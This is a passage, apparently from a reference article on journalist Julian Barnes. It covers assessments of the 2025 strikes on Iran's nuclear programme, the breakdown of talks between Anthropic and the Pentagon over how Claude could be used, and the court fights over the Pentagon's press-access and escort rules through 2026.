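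The day after the story appeared, the CIA released *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025). In it, Ratcliffe cited new intelligence from a "historically reliable and accurate source/method" that the strikes had destroyed several key facilities, which Iran would need years to rebuild. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, also said rebuilding would take years. Israel's atomic energy commission put the setback at "many years". On 2 July the Pentagon estimated one to two years, and its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it was "closer to two" (Flaherty and Luna, *Iran's nuclear program knocked back 'closer to 2 years,' Pentagon says*, ABC News, 2025). The DIA, which is part of the Pentagon, had estimated a few months little more than a week earlier.

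The estimate from Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, was closer to the DIA's. He thought Iran could start enriching uranium again in a "matter of months", even though its facilities were "severely damaged".

The CSIS analysis pointed out that some of these people were estimating how long Iran would need to rebuild its nuclear programme, while others were estimating how long it would need to make a bomb. Before the war Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if it could enrich the material to 90 per cent. If that stockpile survived, and Iran had working centrifuges somewhere, it could finish enriching it without rebuilding everything the United States had bombed. Vice President JD Vance admitted two days after the strikes that the government did not know whether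 it had destroyed the stockpile.

Just Security therefore said that the CIA's account might not contradict the DIA's, and noted that Ratcliffe had not said which "several" facilities he meant. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, answered the point about the stockpile by saying that Iran would have to turn the uranium from a gas into metal to make a weapon, and that it had lost the plant that did this. His argument depends on Iran having no other such plant and being unable to build one quickly.

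The best evidence on how the assessment held up came almost a year later, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report of 4 May 2026 carried by the Miami Herald, cited people familiar with the intelligence. Before the June 2025 strikes, the agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would take about nine months to a year, and two months of new fighting had not changed that estimate.

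Both ends of that range moved by six months, which is somewhat longer than the DIA's first estimate of "only a few months" but much nearer to it than to the Pentagon's two years. The comparison is not exact, because the DIA may have been measuring the whole programme and not the time to a first bomb. Reuters's sources for the figures were again anonymous.

In the same report, Reuters said that the June attacks had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, which supports part of what the administration said. The officials who told CNN that the centrifuges were largely intact were therefore probably too pessimistic. The uranium remains a problem. The IAEA believes that about half of some 440 kilograms is in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has not been able to check. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, told Reuters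 that Iran still had all its nuclear material "as far as we know". David Albright, a former UN inspector, thought that Israel's killing of Iranian scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb, so the real delay may be longer than the agencies estimate.

Gabbard's public statements do not settle the matter, because they differ on whether Iran had begun to recover. In her prepared remarks for a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026, which ODNI published in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that at the hearing she instead said Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage" and still intended to rebuild.

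The Iran story therefore held up better than one would expect of most early reports of bomb damage. The phrase "only a few months" would have misled readers a little if they took it as a firm measurement, but not if they took it as a reason to doubt "obliterated."

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In August 2025 Barnes wrote about cuts at Gabbard's office and about the dismissal of a scientist and AI expert at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In November he reported on CIA plans for Venezuela.

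U.S. forces used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Officials later named this as one of the flashpoints in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In 2018 Barnes wrote about Pentagon planners who hoped that new technology would restore America's lead over China. By early 2026 defence officials were using Claude widely, and Anthropic was the only AI company that had put its technology on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted its $200 million contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons with no human involved. The Pentagon replied that a private contractor could not decide how the government lawfully used its tools.

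Barnes reported on the Pentagon's demand in February. On 1 March he and two Times technology reporters, Sheera Frenkel and Cade Metz, published a detailed account of how the talks had ended two days earlier. The San Juan Daily Star, a newspaper in Puerto Rico, carries the full text under the title *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree, or he would label it a "supply chain risk". The government had typically kept that designation for foreign companies it considered a threat and had never applied it to an American one. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic cooperate, but the Pentagon later dropped that idea.

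By Friday afternoon, the two sides disagreed over only a few words about data on Americans, according to people on both sides. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its model on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. It would not allow the model to be used on unclassified data from commercial sources, such as records of people's locations and web browsing, and it wanted a legally binding promise on this.

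Anthropic was more worried about the data that was not secret. The surveillance act sets rules and gives a court a role in enforcing them, but the government can simply buy much commercial data. A promise to use the model only for lawful purposes would therefore not have ruled out what Anthropic feared.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and main negotiator, asked to speak to Amodei about the wording. Anthropic's executives told him that Amodei was in a meeting and needed more time. The deadline passed, and at 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced that he was cutting the company off. That night Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, announced that his company would supply the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but kept the right to build technical safeguards into them.

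Frenkel, Metz and Barnes opened their article with the missed phone call and concluded that the talks failed because of weeks of frustration between men who disagreed about AI and disliked one another. The details they reported also support a less personal explanation. Michael and Altman began discussing a deal on the Wednesday and had a rough framework within a day. On Friday morning Trump told Hegseth that he had already prepared a post ordering every agency to stop working with Anthropic within six months, and he published it at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. Because the Pentagon had a replacement by then and the president had announced his decision, a call from Amodei might have settled the wording without saving the contract.

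But personal dislike also mattered. During the talks, Michael publicly called Amodei a liar with "a God-complex". Almost everyone involved except Hegseth and Amodei told the news site Axios that Claude would have been the military's default AI if not for those two men. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this on 26 March, nearly four weeks after the Times account.

The article is based on interviews with a dozen people from several companies and government agencies, who held a wide range of views. It is strongest where people with opposing interests agreed, such as on how close the two sides had come. It is weaker on what Michael privately preferred, since the people who said he favoured Altman were anonymous and may have wanted to explain a defeat or a victory. The article disclosed that the Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The San Juan Daily Star's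 version did not mention that Barnes and the Times were also suing the Pentagon and Hegseth over press access. That suit did not concern AI, but readers might have wanted to know about it.

In one passage, Frenkel and colleagues reported that the CIA used Anthropic's technology, and that officials there and at other agencies had privately urged both sides to make a deal. Intelligence is Barnes's beat, but the shared byline does not show who reported what. The passage also suggests that the government was not fully united against Anthropic, because the agencies stood to lose a tool they were already using.

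Anthropic said it would sue over the designation. By 26 March there was still no deal, and Axios thought reaching one would probably require a mediator between Hegseth and Amodei. Anthropic was privately warning officials that the next advance in AI would greatly strengthen both cyberattacks and cyber defences. Axios expected the government's own cyber specialists to push to keep Claude if Anthropic's models stayed ahead of the others.

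## The lawsuits over press access to the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

Barnes covered the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic without a Pentagon press pass. He had handed in his pass the previous October, and he and The New York Times were suing the Defense Department over the rules that led him to do so.

The department began restricting reporters soon after the Senate confirmed Hegseth in January 2025. It first told the Times and several other news organisations to give up their desks in the building under a new "rotation". In May Hegseth restricted the area around his office and required official escorts in some other parts of the building. The department said this would reduce unauthorised disclosures, but cited no incident that made the change necessary. In March, Hegseth and other officials had disclosed details of coming air strikes in Yemen to the editor of The Atlantic, whom they had added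 by mistake to a group chat on the messaging app Signal.

In September Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, circulated draft rules for press passes. Under the draft, information "must be approved for public release" even if it was not classified. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pete Hegseth restricts journalists' access inside Pentagon* reports that Seth Stern of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which runs the tracker, called the rules "a prior restraint on publication", meaning government censorship before publication. Parnell wrote to a press group on 24 September that the approval rule applied to officials, not journalists. This formally addressed Stern's objection, but the department still planned to take passes from reporters who encouraged its staff to break the disclosure rules.

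### The October Policy

The department issued the final version, the October Policy, on 6 October 2025. Under its terms, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later quoted, officials could deny or revoke a PFAC if they "reasonably determined" that the holder posed a "security or safety risk" to the Pentagon's staff or property. They could suspend the pass immediately while they decided. A reporter could do enough to count as a risk by choosing to receive, publish or "solicit" information without authorisation, including some unclassified information. The list of grounds for finding a risk was open-ended.

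Solicitation included approaching a particular employee and making general appeals, such as an advertisement or social media post asking Pentagon staff for tips. The Times has a page on its website that invites tips from anyone.

Reporters had until 15 October to sign an acknowledgement that they had "received, read, and understand" the policy. They did not have to agree with it, and the form stated that they gave up no legal rights by signing. Most pass holders still refused, including those from The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, CNN and Fox News. The Times's lawyers argued that making reporters attest that they understood such an unclear rule was itself a constitutional injury. Signing also carried a practical risk, because a reporter who signed and then lost a pass for asking an official a question could hardly claim not to have understood the policy.

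Barnes's position was a little unusual because his pass had already expired. According to The New York Times' complaint, he had held it since 2004, with one break, until it lapsed at the end of August 2025. The department invited him to renew it, and he did not do so "due to the Policy". He presumably made that decision after the September draft appeared, but the newspaper's lawyers gave no date. He handed in the expired pass on 15 October, the day dozens of Pentagon correspondents left the building.

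The lawyers also wrote that six Times journalists, including Barnes, had held passes before the policy took effect. The court later counted seven, also including him. The court's figure is probably right, because it comes from a statement of facts that both sides accepted.

### The first lawsuit

Barnes and the Times sued the department, Hegseth and Parnell on 4 December 2025. They argued that the policy violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, and the Fifth, which bars the government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law. In a 1970s case about the White House, the federal appeals court in Washington had held that a correspondent's interest in a press pass is a liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment. Because the department issues each pass to an individual, this ruling may help explain why a reporter sued alongside the company.

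The department replied that access to the Pentagon was a privilege officials could grant or withhold. Federal law makes the defence secretary responsible for protecting the building. The department's lawyers also said the rule on solicitation covered only criminal conduct, such as urging an official to disclose secrets illegally, which the First Amendment does not protect.

Judge Paul Friedman heard both sides on 6 March 2026, six days after the United States went to war with Iran. Theodore Boutrous, a lawyer for the Times, told him that the public needed as much information as possible in wartime, according to AP's *Judge weighs New York Times bid to block policy limiting journalists access* (2026). Official briefings gave reporters little of it. Columbia Journalism Review's *The New York Times Takes the Pentagon to Court* (2026) noted that Hegseth's briefing on 2 March was only the fifth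 in the building under the current administration, and the second since October.

On 20 March Friedman granted the plaintiffs summary judgment, a final ruling that a judge can make without a trial when the parties do not dispute the important facts.

Friedman's Fifth Amendment reasoning was about fair notice, the requirement that people be able to tell what a rule forbids. He found that "solicitation" covered any attempt to obtain information that the department had not approved for release. Reporters get information mainly by asking questions, and they could not know in advance which question would lose them their passes. He called the claim that the rule applied only to criminal solicitation "just plain wrong".

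Under the First Amendment, the Pentagon's press areas are a "nonpublic forum", meaning government property that is open only to selected speakers. The government can limit who comes in, but the limits must be reasonable and cannot depend on a speaker's viewpoint. Friedman held that the October Policy failed both tests. On viewpoint, he relied on what officials had said and whom they had let in, and concluded that the policy's true purpose was "to weed out disfavored journalists". Parnell had announced a "next generation of the Pentagon press corps" within weeks of issuing the policy. The new press corps included Laura Loomer, a pro-Trump activist, and Matt Gaetz, a former congressman whom Trump had once chosen as attorney general.

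The department also accepted that the regular presence of reporters had posed no risk to its staff or property, so Friedman rejected its warning that striking down the rules would make the Pentagon less safe. He pointed out that the department had not tried to revoke passes even in 1971, when the government went to court to stop the Times and The Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Barnes and two other witnesses with decades of experience at the Pentagon knew of no case in which the department had revoked a pass over a reporter's work.

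Friedman struck down the challenged provisions for all reporters and permanently barred the department from using them against Times journalists. He ordered it to return the passes of Barnes and six colleagues immediately. He did not rule on another claim, that the policy was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make rules.

### The Interim Policy

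Friedman ruled on a Friday evening. On Monday 23 March, the department told the Times how to collect the passes and, in the same email, sent new rules, called the Interim Policy, that made the passes much less useful. The department closed the Correspondents' Corridor, where reporters had their desks, and promised a workspace at a later date in an annex outside the building. Pass holders could enter only for scheduled briefings, press conferences and interviews arranged through public affairs offices, and an official had to escort them at all times.

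The department also replaced "solicitation" with "intentional inducement of unauthorized disclosure". The new definition was narrower in some respects. It applied to requests to a specific employee who the reporter knew was not authorised to answer, and it exempted general calls for tips and unsolicited information. But if a reporter offered anonymity in exchange for information, officials would presume that the reporter knew the employee lacked permission, and the reporter would have to show otherwise. Most of Barnes's contested stories relied on anonymous sources, so this presumption could have covered much of his ordinary work. Officials may also want anonymity for reasons unrelated to secrecy laws, such as staying on good terms with a superior.

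The next day, Barnes and the Times asked Friedman to enforce his order. The department answered that it had stopped using the provisions he struck down and was free to write new ones, which the plaintiffs would have to challenge separately. Friedman, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected that argument on 9 April. He agreed that an agency can replace an unlawful rule but held that the department had only reworded this one. Timothy Parlatore, an adviser to Hegseth, had helped the plaintiffs' case when he told the Times that the new policy used "more words to say the same thing".

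On escorts, Friedman reasoned that he had ordered the department to restore the reporters' access to the building, not just to return their cards. The department had said it needed escorts because his March ruling had removed its power to screen pass holders. He called this "nonsense", since the ruling had not removed that power. He barred the department from enforcing the challenged parts of the Interim Policy against the Times and told it to restore the access that pass holders had on 20 March.

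The department appealed both rulings on 10 April. In its motion for a stay, the Department of Defense (2026) asked Friedman to suspend his orders on all the new limits on physical access. When he refused, it asked the appeals court only for permission to keep the escorts.

The D.C. Circuit granted this request by two votes to one on 27 April, in *New York Times Company v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Judges Justin Walker and Bradley Garcia thought both sides had serious interests at stake, so they considered which side was likely to win the appeal. The October Policy had no general escort rule, so Friedman's March order had not dealt with one, and he had not ruled on whether requiring escorts would by itself violate the Constitution. The majority thought the department would probably succeed in arguing that its escort rule was new and did not breach his order.

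Judge Michelle Childs dissented, writing that "an injunction is not an invitation to circumvention" and that courts should normally defer to a judge's reading of his own order. In her view, the department had restored the passes but removed most of what made them valuable. The majority's argument about the wording of the March order was stronger, since the order did not mention escorts. But Childs's account of the order's purpose is convincing, because the plaintiffs had sued to get back into the building, and Friedman had said so when he explained why they needed an injunction.

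This stay was narrow and did not revive the rule on inducement or the limits on why reporters could enter. The majority also relied on the department's assurance that reporters would not have to request an escort in advance.

### The second lawsuit

The appeals court had left the constitutional question open, so Barnes and the Times filed a new lawsuit on 18 May that directly challenged the escort rule. They asked Friedman for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. He granted it on 30 June because he thought they would probably prove that the department had retaliated against them. He did not rule on their other arguments.

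To prove retaliation, the plaintiffs had to show that the First Amendment protected what they had done, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from doing it again, and that the government would not have responded that way without a retaliatory motive. The department accepted that the Constitution protected both the newspaper's reporting and its first lawsuit.

Much of the evidence on deterrence came from Barnes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted his written declarations about his work in the Pentagon. He wrote that he often needed to speak to a dozen or more officials and other staff from different press offices in a day, sometimes because events were moving quickly, and that he walked from one office to the next. The most useful conversations "cannot be planned or scheduled in advance", he wrote, because they depended on who was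 in, what had just happened and what the last person had told him. They gave him context and helped him include the military's view in his articles.

Under the Interim Policy, Barnes had to make a separate appointment and get an escort for each conversation, then leave the building. Reporters worked from a library outside the Pentagon and could lose hours waiting and walking back and forth. Barnes wrote that going to the Pentagon was now "rarely worthwhile", but that he would go more often if the department dropped the escort rule. His description of appointments appears to conflict with the department's earlier assurance that nobody would have to request an escort in advance.

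As a plaintiff, Barnes had an interest in describing the loss as serious, but Chris Meagher, a former head of public affairs at the Pentagon, supported him. Meagher testified that informal visits also helped the department, since his staff could correct misunderstandings early and see controversial stories coming. Joel Valdez, the acting press secretary, said that sixty reporters had attended media events under the escort rule and that none had failed to get in for lack of an escort. These figures did not contradict Meagher's testimony, because they covered only attendance at events, and Barnes's complaint was about the conversations reporters had between them.

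The department argued that reporters needed escorts because they learned too much when they walked around the building alone. Kingsley Wilson, the Pentagon press secretary, had said in April that before the October Policy journalists obtained sensitive or classified information "often monthly", including operational plans and intelligence assessments. Wilson said that moving freely let them "observe activity patterns" and identify people who might talk. Parnell added that journalists contacted the press office about such information far less often after October, when most of them had left the building, and that he expected the leaks to resume if they returned.

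Friedman found several problems with the department's argument, though an experienced reporter could plausibly learn something from seeing who was in the building late at night. The department had not mentioned activity patterns in the Interim Policy and raised them only after he had rejected its original explanation. The October Policy had also let the new, friendlier press corps walk around unescorted, and the department had defended that arrangement in court. Thousands of other civilians, including contractors and cafeteria workers, still moved around the building without escorts. The department also could not say that escorts filled a gap left by the ban on solicitation, because it had imposed them together with the reworded ban.

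The figures on press inquiries were also weak evidence, because they measured how often reporters asked the press office about secrets, not how often they obtained them. Richard Stevenson stated in a declaration for the plaintiffs that the Times had not received less nonpublic information since October. This weakens the security argument, but it also shows that the newspaper could still get important stories from outside the building. The harm Barnes described was therefore mostly to the context and accuracy of his reporting, and less to his supply of secrets.

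Friedman cited as evidence of motive a run of hostile remarks that began soon after Hegseth took office and continued into June 2026. Parnell had called the Times "garbage" and a "propaganda machine", and Hegseth had called its reporting "unpatriotic". Friedman concluded that the department would not have imposed the escort rule without this hostility. He barred the department from enforcing the rule and required the plaintiffs to post a one-dollar bond.

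### The July stay and the pending appeals

The department appealed on 2 July and again asked for a stay. On 16 July a different panel of the D.C. Circuit granted the stay by two votes to one, in a second order in *New York Times Company v. United States Department of Defense* (2026).

Judges Karen Henderson and Patricia Millett based their decision on deterrence. The escort rule applied to all reporters, and Barnes and the Times had not argued that officials enforced it unevenly or that it hurt the two of them more than others. The majority thought such a rule was probably not "sufficiently adverse" to count as retaliation against them, and noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the dissenting judge had cited a contrary case. The plaintiffs had offered no ground other than retaliation for refusing the stay.

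Garcia had voted for the April stay but dissented this time, explaining that Friedman had now ruled on the escort rule itself, which Friedman had not done in April. Garcia also saw no precedent for the majority's position. The test for an adverse action is meant to exclude only trivial ones, and he cited earlier decisions suggesting that even refusing to hold a birthday party for an employee could qualify. He wrote that if the threat of a constant escort would deter one journalist, it made little sense that the effect would disappear once the government threatened every journalist. The effect might even grow, because a reporter who cared about colleagues would not want to subject them to the rule.

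Garcia's argument fits the test better, since the test depends on how an ordinary person would react, not on how many people a rule affects. But the majority's caution has some merit. Governments often make general rules after bad publicity, and if hostile remarks by officials were enough to turn such a rule into retaliation, judges would have to examine the motives behind many of them. The majority did not reject Friedman's finding about the department's motive, so its order leaves open the possibility that officials acted out of hostility to the Times and still did nothing unlawful, because they restricted everyone.

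The panel had suspended Friedman's decision, though Singh (2026) wrote in a Reuters report, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists*, that it had "overturned" the decision. A spokesperson for the Times called the order an "interim decision" and welcomed the court's promise to hear the appeal quickly. The court set 18 September as the final deadline for written arguments, with a hearing on the first suitable date after that.

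There was still no sign of a decision by early December 2026. On 11 August, Friedman paused the second lawsuit at both sides' request and told them to report back within 14 days of an appeals ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New York Times v. Department of Defense*, updated on 16 October, lists no later docket entry. The first lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was still listed as ongoing in mid-November.

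Friedman's judgment of 20 March is therefore the only final one in either case, and the department's appeal against it is pending. The provisions of the October Policy that he struck down remain void. His April order enforcing the judgment also remains in force, except for the part on escorts, so the department still cannot apply the inducement rule to Barnes or limit him to scheduled events. The June injunction and the two stays are temporary. Because of the stays, the department can require Barnes to have an escort whenever he is in the Pentagon, at least until the appeals court rules.
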